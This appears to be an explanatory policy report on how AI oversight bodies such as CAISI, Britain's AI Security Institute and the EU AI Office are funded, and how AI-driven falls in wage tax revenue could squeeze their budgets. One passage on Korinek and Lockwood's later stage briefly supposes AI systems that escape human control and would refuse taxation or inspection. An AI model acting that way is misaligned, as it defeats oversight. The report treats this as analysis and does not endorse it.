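# Paying for AI regulators when tax revenue from work declines

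## What regulators need money for and where it comes from

An AI oversight body is a public organisation that tests, supervises or regulates companies that build AI systems. Some can issue binding orders, such as the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against makers of general-purpose models. AI safety institutes evaluate advanced models and usually have no power to punish anyone. The best known are Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026. Both kinds of body deal mainly with frontier developers, the companies that train general-purpose models using the most computing power.

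Governments pay for most AI oversight out of general taxation, much of which comes from taxes on wages. If AI moves income from workers to the owners of AI systems, governments may have less to spend on oversight while the firms they oversee grow richer. The obvious alternative is to charge those firms, but whether that would help depends on how a regulator's budget works, which other industries have long experience with.

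### What the work costs

To test a model, evaluators give it tasks that would reveal a dangerous ability, such as finding software flaws that criminals could exploit, and repeat the tasks many times with different instructions and tools. They have to pay for computing time, engineers whom AI developers also want to hire, and outside specialists, such as chemists to judge whether the model's chemistry is correct. New models make old tests too easy, so evaluators have to keep paying for new ones.

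Reading company reports takes less equipment but more judgement, because even when a developer's account of its own safety tests is accurate, the reader has to know the subject well enough to notice a test that the company left out. Inspectors also need secure storage for companies' trade secrets and legal advice on what companies must hand over. Enforcement is the hardest item to budget for, because one contested fine can occupy lawyers for years and regulators can't know in advance which companies will challenge a fine. Ireland's utilities regulator sets aside a contingency fund each year, partly for legal challenges, according to *Financial resources*, a study by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries.

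*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds less visible items, including technical standards, auditing capacity and a system for receiving incident reports. It argues that existing and proposed AI laws assume this capacity exists but don't fund it, and that annual appropriations alone won't build it. For fiscal 2026, Congress allotted up to $10 million to CAISI, now called CAISSI.

Regulators need much of their money to gather knowledge about the industries they oversee. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites Maureen Ohlhausen, a former US trade commissioner, who argues that regulators need more detailed knowledge when industries are more complex and rules more prescriptive, and that this knowledge goes out of date as the industry changes. In *Regulatory governance of the digital economy*, written for the OECD in 2026, Philipp Paech of the London School of Economics compares digital regulators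 with bank supervisors before the 2008 crisis, who also knew less than the firms they supervised. He concludes that governing the digital economy will take resources on the scale of the financial reforms after that crisis. Paech argues by analogy from eighteen case studies, so his conclusion indicates the rough scale of resources needed but doesn't provide a budget for any particular AI body.

These costs also recur every year. The OECD describes a regulator that used temporary money to cover a permanent increase in its duties, and warns that this can lead to a "hiring treadmill" of short contracts that give the regulator little reason to invest in its staff's skills. That would hurt an AI regulator more than most, because new evaluators take a long time to become useful.

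### Where the money comes from

Most AI oversight bodies depend on appropriations, money that a legislature grants to a public body, usually a year at a time. Economic regulators, which oversee industries such as energy, water, transport and telecoms, depend on them less. Of the 57 that the OECD surveyed in 2021, half got all their money from industry fees, 28 percent got all of it from the national budget, and 22 percent used a mixture.

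Regulators funded from the national budget worried that governments would move their money to other bodies or to emergencies, while those funded by fees worried about a slump in the industry. Regulators with mixed funding were the most likely to report a shortage, with 41 percent saying they had too little money over the previous five years, though a majority in every group said they had enough. The OECD does not claim that mixing sources causes shortages, and the survey went out during the COVID-19 pandemic, which had reduced travel and cut the income of some transport regulators. Utilities also have far steadier customers than AI companies do.

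Industry can pay in two ways. A user fee is a charge for a specific service by the regulator, such as reviewing an application. A levy is a charge that all firms in a regulated group must pay, whether or not they request a service. American statutes often call it an "assessment". The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, treats both as "regulatory user fees". GAO's *Federal User Fees* (2015) examined ten of them at six agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses both, billing companies by the hour for licensing and inspection and charging licence holders an annual sum towards its other costs.

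Whether a regulator charges for each approval or bills a whole industry affects how it collects the money and how steadily the money arrives. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) refuses to certify a new engine until the manufacturer has paid. A regulator that bills a whole industry has no certificate to withhold, so it must check records and invoices instead, but its income is steadier. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, told the Government Accountability Office that they could predict revenue from annual charges on existing drugs and factories better than revenue from fees on new applications.

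User fees suit AI oversight poorly. An institute that tests a model because the public may be at risk is not providing the developer with a service, and where the law requires no licence, there is no application to charge for. A levy requires neither a service nor an application. Even when companies do request a service, governments often split the cost. Drug makers, for example, pay only part of the cost of reviewing their drugs, and general revenue covers the rest because the public also benefits, according to GAO's *Designing and Implementing Federal User Fees* (2015). Other governments use full cost recovery, setting fees and levies to match what the regulator spends. Four in five of the fee-funded regulators in the OECD survey do this.

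Companies can also help a regulator directly, for example by lending it computing time or an engineer, or by letting it test a model before release. This help may never appear in the regulator's accounts, and the company can stop providing it unless a law or contract requires otherwise. Private organisations that assess AI systems are already in a similar position. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), they generally depend on philanthropy and payments from frontier developers.

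Lastly, a legislature can fund a regulator through permanent law, so that the money arrives without a yearly vote. The law can reserve income from a particular tax or fee for the regulator, which is called earmarked revenue, or require a transfer from another public body. When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2010, it entitled the bureau to a transfer from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, of up to 12 percent of the Reserve's operating expenses. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 2024, though Congress can still change it.

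Statutory protection overlaps with the other sources of funding. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, is funded by industry levies that by law do not count as government funds or appropriated money. Knowing where a regulator's money comes from therefore isn't enough to tell whether that money has statutory protection.

### Four decisions behind a budget

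Any regulator's budget depends on four separate decisions: who sets the amount, who pays, who holds the money until the regulator spends it, and who can withhold it. In the United States, for example, GAO explains that an agency needs one authority to charge a fee and another to spend what it collects, and Congress can grant the first without the second.

Suppose a country creates a Model Inspectorate and charges ten frontier developers $8 million each. The $80 million goes to the treasury, and parliament votes each year on how much of it the inspectorate may spend. In the first year parliament approves $50 million, and the other $30 million stays in an account the inspectorate can't use. The inspectorate then delays the release of a popular model, some members of parliament side with the company, and parliament approves $35 million the next year. The inspectorate's budget falls by 30%, but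 the developers still pay $80 million, and taxpayers save nothing because the fees were already funding the inspectorate.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, collects fees from exchanges and companies but can spend them only when Congress appropriates the money. For years it collected more than Congress let it spend, and by the end of fiscal 2014 the unavailable balance had reached $6.6 billion. SEC officials told GAO that the balance came from an old fee structure, and the agency now adjusts its main fee every year to match its appropriation. The EPA's engine fees had also built up, to a balance of $370 million, while Congress paid for the engine programme out of ordinary appropriations.

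Congress has settled the same questions differently for four American financial regulators. *Independence of Federal Financial Regulators* (2023), by the Congressional Research Service, which works for Congress, describes the arrangements below. One of the four, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), regulates derivatives markets.

| Regulator | Who sets the amount | Who pays | Who holds the money | Who can withhold it |
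|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFTC | Congress, yearly | Taxpayers | The Treasury | Congress, in the yearly vote |
| SEC | Congress, yearly, apart from a reserve of up to $100 million a year | Exchanges and companies that issue securities | The Treasury, apart from that reserve | Congress, in the yearly vote |
| OCC | The head of the agency | Banks | The agency, which may invest surpluses in Treasury bonds | Congress, by passing a new law |
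| CFPB | The director, up to a legal cap | The Federal Reserve | An account at the Federal Reserve | Congress, by passing a new law |

Who pays for an agency still matters when Congress sets its total budget. Legislators who cut the CFTC's budget can give the money to another agency in the same bill, but cutting the SEC's budget frees no money because the SEC's fees fall by the same amount. The research service infers that the CFTC may therefore face slightly more pressure on its budget. The SEC is still as exposed as the CFTC to legislators who dislike what it does.

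Outside the United States, regulators often have more say over their fees. Of the fee-funded regulators in the OECD survey, 43 percent set their own fees and another 45 percent propose a level to parliament or government. The OECD wants someone independent to check the fees when a regulator sets its own. It also sees a risk of a conflict of interest when ministers set them, since the government may own companies in the industry.

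A firm billed for regulation may not bear the cost, because companies often pass it on to their customers, as officials on GAO's panel pointed out. In Belgium, consumers paid for the energy regulator openly until the end of 2021, through surcharges on electricity and gas that reached the regulator through suppliers and network operators. Since January 2022, energy users have supplied the money through a special excise duty on electricity and gas. The finance ministry collects the duty and pays the regulator up to the budget that parliament approves.

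A regulator can get through a bad year more easily if it can keep unspent money. Only 11 percent of the surveyed regulators can carry money forward freely, and 49 percent can do so under certain conditions. Latvia's utilities regulator keeps its surplus in a treasury account, and if the account grows beyond a quarter of fee revenue, companies get the excess back through lower fees.

Bodies other than the legislature can also withhold a regulator's money. For more than one in four regulators, the budget authority can change an approved budget without asking the legislature, and about one in three may face spending controls that need no legislative approval. Under some statutes, withholding is automatic. The FDA must refund its prescription drug fees in any year when Congress appropriates less than a set amount for the agency. A similar rule covers the EPA's pesticide fees, though Congress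 has at times waived it. Under such rules, a regulator that loses tax funding can lose its fee income too.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that AI companies pay in advance for outside verification of their systems, without choosing the evaluator or influencing the result. A fund administrator would hold the money and keep a reserve, while a separate, publicly accountable body would approve the budget and fees. The proposal borrows from the SEC-supervised board that oversees US company auditors.

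### Capability, budget independence and capture

A capable regulator has enough people who understand the industry, the equipment and information they need, and the legal power to act on what they find. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), a scheme for grading countries' AI policies, scores resources and expertise separately from independence and authority. This is sensible because a safety institute can employ excellent engineers and still depend on one minister's goodwill, and a regulator with a guaranteed income can spend it on people who don't understand the models.

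Budget independence is the degree to which a regulator's income is protected from people in government or industry who want to influence its decisions. Quintyn and Taylor's International Monetary Fund pamphlet, *Should Financial Sector Regulators Be Independent?* (2004), lists it as one of four kinds of independence, alongside freedom to write rules, freedom to supervise firms, and a secure position outside the government hierarchy. They think it depends mainly on how much control government or parliament has over the size and use of the budget. If the regulator must be funded by taxes, they want it to propose its own budget based on objective criteria. The international standard for bank supervisors, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Principle 2* (2024), calls for "budgetary processes that do not undermine autonomy" and, separately, for adequate resources.

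Regulatory capture is a regulator's consistent tendency to serve the industry it oversees in ways that harm the public. One lenient decision isn't enough to show capture, because it may have been the right decision. Quintyn and Taylor describe its outward signs as rules that keep industry's costs down without weighing those costs against public benefits, and exemptions for individual firms. Money is only one cause of capture. *Law Proofing the Future* draws on the economist Ernesto Dal Bó to explain another, in which firms supply expertise that the regulator lacks, and that expertise is mixed with the firms' self-interest. A regulator too poor to hire its own experts is more exposed to this, whoever funds it. Later sections discuss how far fees themselves lead to capture.

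Politicians and companies can want different things from the same regulator. In an OECD example, an electricity operator's costs justify a price rise, but politicians oppose it because voters will dislike it, and the operator lobbies for a larger one. Quintyn and Taylor worried more about pressure from politicians than from industry. They cite Indonesia, where supervisors hesitated to act against banks with ties to the Suharto family, and Korea, where weak supervision by the finance ministry encouraged excessive risk-taking before the 1997 crisis. Industry fees, they write, reduce political interference but make the regulator more dependent on the industry, and the fees may stop coming in during a crisis, when firms are least able to pay. They recommend that the regulator and the government set the fees jointly and that the regulator build up a reserve. They worried more about politicians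 partly because many governments had a stake in their own banks, so their view may not hold for AI, where a few very rich companies would pay the fees.

Political control of a regulator's budget also has a proper use, because legislators answer to voters and a yearly vote lets them correct a regulator that wastes money or exceeds its powers. The Congressional Research Service's *Economics of Federal User Fees* reports a concern that fees bypass this scrutiny and weaken Congress's power over spending. However, although a developer can't withhold money from a tax-funded regulator, it can lobby the legislators who vote on the regulator's budget. The research service notes that Congress can use a spending bill to forbid an agency to carry out a specific activity, including writing a rule.

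## How AI could shrink tax revenue, and whether regulators would feel it

### How much revenue comes from work

About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labor, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), an article for the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation. Payroll taxes bring in about 36 percent of the total and individual income tax about 49 percent. Only about a fifth of the income tax comes from business and investment income. The rest of it includes tax on pensions, so people now in work pay somewhat less than three quarters of the total.

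A more recent figure comes from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget forecasts for Congress. From October 2025 to April 2026, withheld taxes, most of which employers deduct from pay, made up $2.23 trillion of the $3.32 trillion in federal receipts, or 67 percent, according to CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026).

Other rich countries rely less on taxing work and more on taxing consumption. According to the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025), income taxes supplied 36.4 percent of the average member's tax revenue in 2023. Companies paid 11.9 points of that, so about a quarter of all revenue came from individuals' incomes. Social security contributions, which fall mainly on wages, brought in roughly another quarter. Germany depends on work far more than the average because payroll contributions pay for most of its health insurance and pensions. Individual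 income tax and social contributions together supply about two thirds of its tax revenue.

So far these taxes have been growing. The OECD (2025) reported that in 2024 social contributions rose as a share of GDP in 26 of 36 OECD countries and individual income tax revenue rose in 28, as governments raised effective tax rates on labor.

The effect on regulators depends on which taxes fall, as well as by how much. American payroll taxes go almost entirely to Social Security and Medicare, the pension and health programmes for older people, and can't pay for an agency such as CAISI. A fall in payroll tax revenue would hurt regulators only if Congress covered the shortfall in those programmes with general revenue, which also funds agencies.

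### Korinek and Lockwood's two stages

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), University of Virginia economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood ask what would happen to this tax base if machines could do essentially all paid work. They don't treat this scenario as certain, and say they chose it because it is where ordinary tax advice would most need rethinking. Korinek has an unpaid seat on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, a frontier developer that had no input into the Brookings article.

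In what the paper calls the post-labor economy, machines take over more of the work and their owners receive the income, but people still do most of the consuming. Governments could raise tax rates on the remaining wages, but the paper shows that the revenue this can bring in is limited. Let *s* be the labor share of output and *e* a measure of how strongly people cut their hours when take-home pay falls. The most a government can raise from wages, as a share of output, is then *s* / (1 + *e* × *s*), which shrinks towards zero as *s* does.

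If *e* is 0.5, the ceiling is about 46 percent of output when the labor share is 60 percent, 26 percent when it is 30 percent, and below 10 percent when it is 10 percent. All American taxes, including state and local ones, come to about 25 percent of output, so on these numbers the ceiling wouldn't fall below current taxes until the labor share was below 30 percent. Reaching the ceiling at that point would take a tax rate of about 87 percent on wages, which no government is likely to try. Problems would start much earlier, as tax rates stayed roughly the same and the income they apply to grew more slowly than the economy.

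The formula gives revenue as a share of output, and a smaller share of a much larger economy can still be more money. Korinek and Lockwood note that wages could rise or fall in dollars, depending on how much AI adds to output.

Their main remedy is a tax on consumption. It reaches income whoever receives it, because shareholders pay it when they spend their dividends, just as workers do when they spend their wages. They object to most taxes on capital because those penalise saving, which a consumption tax doesn't. They make an exception for taxes on "rents", which are profits above what investors need to make an investment worthwhile, and they expect AI companies with little competition to earn a lot of these. A flat consumption tax that replaced every American tax would need a rate of about 37.5 percent.

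In the later stage, which they call the AGI-centered economy, consumption taxes fail too. AI systems produce most of the output and use a growing share of it for data centres, power plants and other things that serve their purposes, none of which people consume. An AI company that ran itself and reinvested its surplus might report very little taxable profit. The only large tax base left would be the AI systems' capital.

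The paper treats taxing AI as a harvesting problem, like deciding how much timber to cut from a growing forest. An AI entity owns all the capital, and the government takes a fraction of what the entity doesn't use up and gives it to people. A higher tax gives people more now but slows the growth that would fund later payments. Under the simplest assumptions, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists often put at around 4 percent.

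In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), Harvard Business School economist Matthew Weinzierl finds these changes less radical than Korinek and Lockwood do. He notes that most rich countries already have value-added taxes, and that nearly all tax dividends, capital gains and company profits regardless of economic theory. He agrees that consumption taxes will probably grow. At the later stage, if people still control the AI systems, he considers taxing capital an ordinary policy and thinks the lost investment would matter little in a very rich world. If people don't control them, he can't see why the systems would allow the tax.

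That last objection seems right, and it applies to oversight as much as to tax, since a government that can't collect money from an AI system can hardly inspect it either. The post-labor stage is therefore the one that matters for a regulator's budget. The danger at that stage is mostly timing, because revenue from wages would decline without any new law, while a legislature would have to pass a new consumption tax. The US federal government would have the most catching up to do, because it has no value-added tax.

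### How far wages would have to fall

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that opposes taxes on AI computing power, thinks the worry is overblown. Its May 2026 paper, *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, rests on a small model that starts with a labor share of 57 percent and federal revenue of about $4.7 trillion. If the share holds steady, economic growth lifts revenue to about $4.9 trillion the next year. The share would have to fall to about 52 percent within the year to cancel that growth, then to about 47 percent in the second year and about 21 percent by the tenth to keep revenue below $4.7 trillion. ITIF says the share has fallen by an average of 0.1 percent a year over the past 73 years.

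ITIF applies a tax rate of 17 percent to labor income, and federal revenue is also about 17 percent of GDP, so each point that the labor share loses reduces revenue by about 1 percent, or $47 billion. GDP grew by about 4.4 percent a year from 2004 to 2024, the period ITIF uses, so a fall of a little over four points offsets the revenue gain from one year's growth. ITIF lowers the share in whole points, so it arrives at 52 percent.

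The assumed 17 percent tax rate on labor income implies that labor supplies only 57 percent of federal revenue. If labor supplies three quarters, as Korinek and Lockwood estimate, the rate is about 22 percent, and each one-point fall in labor's share of income reduces revenue by more. The assumed growth rate includes inflation, which raises a regulator's salaries and rents along with the government's revenue. CBO expects growth after inflation of only about 1.8 percent a year from 2027.

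By contrast, ITIF's treatment of capital exaggerates the loss, because it assumes that income moving from workers to owners is untaxed. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, put the tax rate on extra capital income from AI at about 15 percent. Reworking ITIF's calculation with these figures gives the following results.

| Assumptions | Fall in the labor share that cancels one year's revenue growth |
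|---|---|
| ITIF's own | About 4 points |
| Labor tax rate of 22 percent | About 3 points |
| Growth after inflation, 1.8 percent | About 2 points |
| Labor tax rate of 22 percent, capital tax rate of 15 percent | About 10 points |
| All three changes together | About 4 points |

ITIF's main claim still holds, because even a two-point fall in one year would be far outside the historical pattern. But the model leaves out spending. A government whose revenue stays level is in serious difficulty if its pension, health and interest bills are rising, and those bills compete with a regulator for money.

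### What has happened to wages and revenue so far

The labor share of the American nonfarm business sector was 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is one point from ITIF's threshold, but the two aren't directly comparable because ITIF's labor share of 57 percent for 2023 comes from a different series.

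BLS (2026) put the second quarter at 52.8 percent in its previous release, then revised the data back to 2021, so the two numbers don't show a recovery. They don't show the effect of AI either. The share has been falling for decades, and GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among the causes. A commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) blames automation, but the national figures can't separate one cause from another.

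Federal revenue has held up, reaching a record $5.40 trillion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, up 3 percent, according to Reuters' *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). It would have risen by about 6 percent if the government hadn't had to refund $145 billion in tariffs after losing a Supreme Court case.

Some of the income that goes to owners reaches the Treasury through their personal tax returns, but much less of it arrives through companies. According to CBO, withheld taxes grew by 3 percent in the seven months to April, while other income and payroll taxes, which include taxes on business and investment income, grew by 11 percent. Corporate income tax receipts fell by $86 billion, or 24 percent, in the first nine months of the fiscal year (The Fiscal Times, *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026*, 2026). A likely reason is that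 the 2025 tax law lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment at once, and AI companies and their suppliers buy a lot of it.

### What forecasters expect

CBO projects no erosion of the tax base. CBO (2026) expects revenue to rise from 17.5 percent of GDP in 2026 to 17.8 percent in 2036, slightly above the fifty-year average. In CBO's *By the Numbers* (2026), wages and salaries stay at about 42 percent of GDP throughout, while domestic corporate profits fall from 11.1 percent to 10.0 percent. The 42 percent excludes benefits, so it isn't comparable with the labor share above.

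These projections assume that AI will have modest effects. Fortune (2026) reported that CBO expects AI to make output only 1 percent higher by 2036 than it would otherwise be. The projection is evidence of what happens if AI turns out to be a fairly ordinary technology, but it is little help in judging the case Korinek and Lockwood have in mind.

The economists Dynan, Elmendorf (who ran CBO from 2009 to 2015) and Sheiner took CBO's thirty-year projection, in which federal debt rises from 101 percent of GDP to 175 percent, and added four versions of what AI might do. They don't say how likely any of the four is.

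| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Fall in number of workers | Who receives the extra income | Federal debt after 30 years, against the projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 39 points of GDP lower |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth | 49 points lower |
| Jobs go and new ones appear | 0.5 points | 2 percent | The richest fifth | 49 points lower |
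| Capital wins | 1 point | 6 percent | Capital owners in the richest fifth | 49 points lower |

Debt ends up lower in every scenario, even the one where workers get none of the gains. The scenario where capital wins has twice the extra growth of the two above it, but debt falls no further because the government collects so much less from owners. The economists assume that half of the new capital income comes from fresh investment, taxed at about 10 percent, and half from existing assets and unusually high profits, taxed at about 28 percent. They lower the 19 percent average to 15 to allow for evasion. Households in the richest fifth pay 25.9 percent on their income overall. If the extra income had gone to those households as a mixture of wages and profits, debt would have been 94 points lower.

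The result looks much less reassuring for regulators than for public finances, because the budget improves partly by holding down the kind of spending that oversight bodies depend on. In the scenario where everyone gains, extra revenue accounts for only 2 of the 39 points, while 30 come from government spending growing more slowly than the economy. Part of that is discretionary spending, which Congress votes on each year and which pays for defence, research and most regulators not funded by fees. In the model, this spending shrinks by about a quarter relative to the economy, to 4.5 percent of GDP in 2056, compared with 6.1 percent in 2025.

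The economists doubt that Congress would let this happen. Nondefence discretionary spending has shown no trend relative to GDP for six decades, so they suspect part of the improvement is illusory. If they are right, funding for regulators as a group would keep pace with GDP, and debt would be higher than the table suggests. All four scenarios also assume that AI speeds up growth. None covers an economy in which AI replaces many workers but adds little to output, which would be the worst case for tax revenue.

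### The cost of oversight against the size of the budget

The $10 million that Congress allotted to CAISI is about 0.0002 percent of $4.7 trillion. At its 2026 rate, the federal government spends $10 million in about 43 seconds. An oversight body a hundred times larger would cost $1 billion a year, still only about 0.02 percent of revenue.

If the labor share fell by one point and the government lost $47 billion, closing CAISI would recover about 1/4,700 of the loss. No plausible fall in revenue would make AI oversight unaffordable for a national government of any size, and cutting it would not fix a serious shortfall.

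American states have less room to borrow through a bad year than the federal government does because, as Dynan and colleagues note, state rules keep operating budgets close to balance. A state with its own AI regulator would have to cut something as soon as its income tax receipts dropped, and a new agency with few defenders would be easy to cut.

### How a shortfall reaches a regulator

Social Security, Medicare and interest payments go out under permanent law, without a yearly vote. When they grow faster than revenue, they put pressure on discretionary spending, which Congress does vote on each year. CRFB (2026), an analysis of CBO's numbers by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits, projects that Social Security and health spending will rise from 11.2 percent of GDP in 2025 to 12.5 percent in 2036, and net interest from 3.2 percent to 4.6 percent.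 The combined increase is 2.7 points of GDP, while revenue grows by a fraction of a point. CBO expects discretionary spending to shrink relative to the economy over the same period, even without accounting for AI taking jobs.

Large job losses would also increase demands on the federal budget. In the scenario in which capital wins, 6 percent of workers lose their jobs, or about ten million people in today's labor force. Dynan and colleagues discuss longer unemployment benefits, wage top-ups for people forced into worse jobs, and public health insurance for those who lose coverage along with their jobs. A universal payment of $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defense and interest. Elmendorf told The Center Square, a news service, that he had seen no sign of Congress grappling with what AI might do to taxes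 and spending.

These pressures would give legislators a reason to set a lower total for discretionary spending, though they wouldn't force Congress to cut a small agency. Committees would then have to divide the cuts. Agencies whose work voters notice, such as those that run airports or veterans' hospitals, defend their budgets better than one whose success is harder to see because it consists of preventing accidents.

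Spending cuts can fall unevenly, as they did in Britain after the financial crisis. In 2010 the government planned to cut departmental budgets, apart from health and overseas aid, by an average of 19 percent over four years. It cut its funding for the Health and Safety Executive, which inspects workplaces, by 35 percent. In March 2011 ministers announced that the executive would cut proactive inspections, which are visits that don't follow an accident or a complaint, by a third, or about 11,000 a year. The funding cut saved well under 0.1 percent of public spending.

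Local regulators did worse. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, reported in 2016 that the number of trading standards staff, who check for unsafe goods and dishonest traders, had more than halved since 2009. Councils pay for trading standards from the same budgets as the care they must by law provide for elderly people and children.

American states followed a similar course after 2008. The Environmental Integrity Project, a campaign group, compared state pollution-control agencies in 2008 and 2018 and found that 30 states had cut the agencies' funding after inflation and 40 had cut their staff. State revenues had recovered by 2018, so a shortage of money can't explain why the cuts lasted. The comparison doesn't cover inspections, and a campaign group chose what to count.

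Austerity wasn't the only cause of the cuts in either country. British ministers said openly that they wanted fewer inspections to ease the burden on businesses, and some would probably have cut the executive's budget even in a good year. Supporters of the cuts could fairly point out that deaths at work didn't rise in the years that followed. The effects of cutting AI oversight may be harder to judge, because the accidents it exists to prevent are rare or have never happened. A legislature could go years without learning whether a cut had done any harm.

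The Health and Safety Executive replaced part of its lost grant by charging companies. Since October 2012 it has billed firms by the hour, initially at £124, when an inspector finds a serious breach of the law. Companies that comply pay nothing, so the income depends on how many breaches inspectors find. Businesses soon complained that this gave inspectors a reason to find them.

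## How AI safety institutes and the EU AI Office are funded

CAISI, Britain's AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office, the best-known AI oversight bodies, are all publicly funded, and AI developers pay them nothing. Unlike Britain's workplace inspectors, they can't bill firms that they catch breaking the law. New York is an exception, having chosen to fund its own AI office through a levy on developers.

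### CAISSI's $10 million

No law specifically establishes CAISSI, so a Commerce Secretary who wanted to merge or close it wouldn't need Congress to repeal one. The Commerce Department created it under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and has since renamed it twice. It was set up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory that develops measurement methods and technical standards. CAISSI can test a company's unreleased model only if the company agrees.

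Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026. According to Federal Budget IQ, which tracks federal spending, congressional negotiators directed "no less than" $55 million of this to AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million of that to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISSI). This wording protects NIST's AI work better than it protects CAISSI, because NIST could give CAISSI $6 million and still do what the negotiators asked. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists a base of $11 million for CAISSI, slightly more than the negotiators' $10 million. It also lists 93 positions, equivalent to about 82 full-time staff, for all of NIST's AI work in 2026, and only some of these are at CAISSI.

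The yearly money also comes late. The agreement on fiscal 2026 funding appeared in January 2026, three months into the fiscal year. Even after the president signs a spending law, the executive branch reviews NIST's plan for using the money (Gates and Szakal, *NIST Budget Update*, 2026). NIST can reduce the effect of these delays by carrying money forward. It received $51.0 million for AI in fiscal 2025 and committed only $38.2 million. For fiscal 2026 it planned to commit $70.0 million, $14.0 million more than that year's appropriation.

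For fiscal 2027 the Trump administration asked Congress to raise the centre's base by $16 million, to $27 million, and to add 34 positions, according to NIST's submission. (Gates and Szakal give the total as $28 million, apparently because they include an inflation adjustment.) No other NIST programme would get an increase. Excluding one-off projects that members of Congress chose, NIST's budget would fall 28 percent, from $1,184 million to $854 million, with cuts of 32 percent to quantum research and 35 percent to biotechnology.

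Of the extra $16 million, $11 million would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models and $5 million for research and published evaluations. In the request, NIST set a target of eight evaluation reports on frontier models in 2027 and twelve a year from 2029, compared with four and five without the increase.

In June, House appropriators, the members who write spending bills, proposed $725.4 million for NIST's laboratories, slightly below the administration's request and 14 percent below 2026. With that total, expanding CAISI would mean taking money from other NIST research. In April, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) urged the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee to fund NIST's AI work fully, and OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money.

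OpenAI's request is a case of a developer lobbying over a tax-funded budget. It doesn't show regulatory capture, since a company may just want credible tests of its models.

### Why an authorization is not money

The US Congress uses authorization laws to set up programmes and state how much they may receive, and supplies the money separately through appropriations. Under the House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032 would be "authorized to be appropriated" for the centre, but this wording does not let officials hire staff or buy computing time. That requires wording like that in the Senate's draft spending bill for 2027, which provides that sums "are appropriated, out of any money in the Treasury".

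Congress can fund a programme without authorizing it. CAISSI already receives appropriations with no authorization of its own, and Congress often keeps funding programmes whose authorizations have lapsed. Appropriators can also give an authorized programme less than the authorized amount, or nothing. If the House bill became law and appropriators repeated their 2026 wording, CAISSI would have a statute, a longer list of duties and up to $10 million.

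The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25, 2026, although its sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, thought the authorized funding was too low. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he offered an amendment to raise the authorization to $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment, saying that it wasn't yet possible to know how much the centre needed. Brian Babin, who chairs the committee, also favoured a higher figure but didn't want to endanger the bill. According to committee records, members still added to the centre's work by voice vote, directing it to research ways of explaining how models reach their outputs and to assess trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own.

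The $20 million proposed by the bill's supporters in the House would be double what Congress allowed the centre in 2026. It is $7 million less than the Trump administration requested for 2027, even though the administration has mostly taken a hands-off approach to AI.

The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary appoint no more than 15 "critical technical experts" outside the usual civil service rules, at salaries as high as the vice president's. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove this cap but withdrew that too, because he didn't yet know the right number. The centre could still hire as many people as it could afford under ordinary rules, at ordinary pay.

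A statute would give the centre some protection. While the law lasted, closing the centre would take an act of Congress, and the Commerce Secretary would have to report its budget and staffing gaps to two congressional committees every year. The director would have a seat in White House discussions of AI policy. But the Secretary would appoint the director with no fixed term, and the director would decide whether to publish each evaluation. The June 16 draft also expires five years after enactment, even though it authorizes money through September 2032. If Congress passed it in early 2027, the centre would lose its legal basis in early 2032, months before the authorized funding ended.

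The bill would not make CAISSI a regulator, because it rules out any power to make or enforce rules. The centre would test companies' models under voluntary agreements. No federal or state government could use what a developer tells the centre to regulate the related activity. For example, New York's levy-funded office couldn't base an order on that information.

The Senate has been slow to settle funding for fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1. On November 12, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) was still a committee draft, with a placeholder for a date in June. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81.06 billion for everything the bill covers, including the Justice Department, NASA and preparations for the 2030 census.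 It supports AI research at NIST as one of several scientific aims and mentions limited resources.

When Congress misses the start of a fiscal year, it usually passes a stopgap law that funds agencies at close to the previous year's rate and delays new projects. An agency can't safely offer 34 new jobs on stopgap funding, and good candidates are unlikely to wait.

The Senate draft takes a different approach to the International Trade Administration, another part of the Commerce Department, by letting it keep and spend $12 million of its own fees. A similar provision would bring CAISI no money for now, since it charges no fees.

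### CAISSI and the White House

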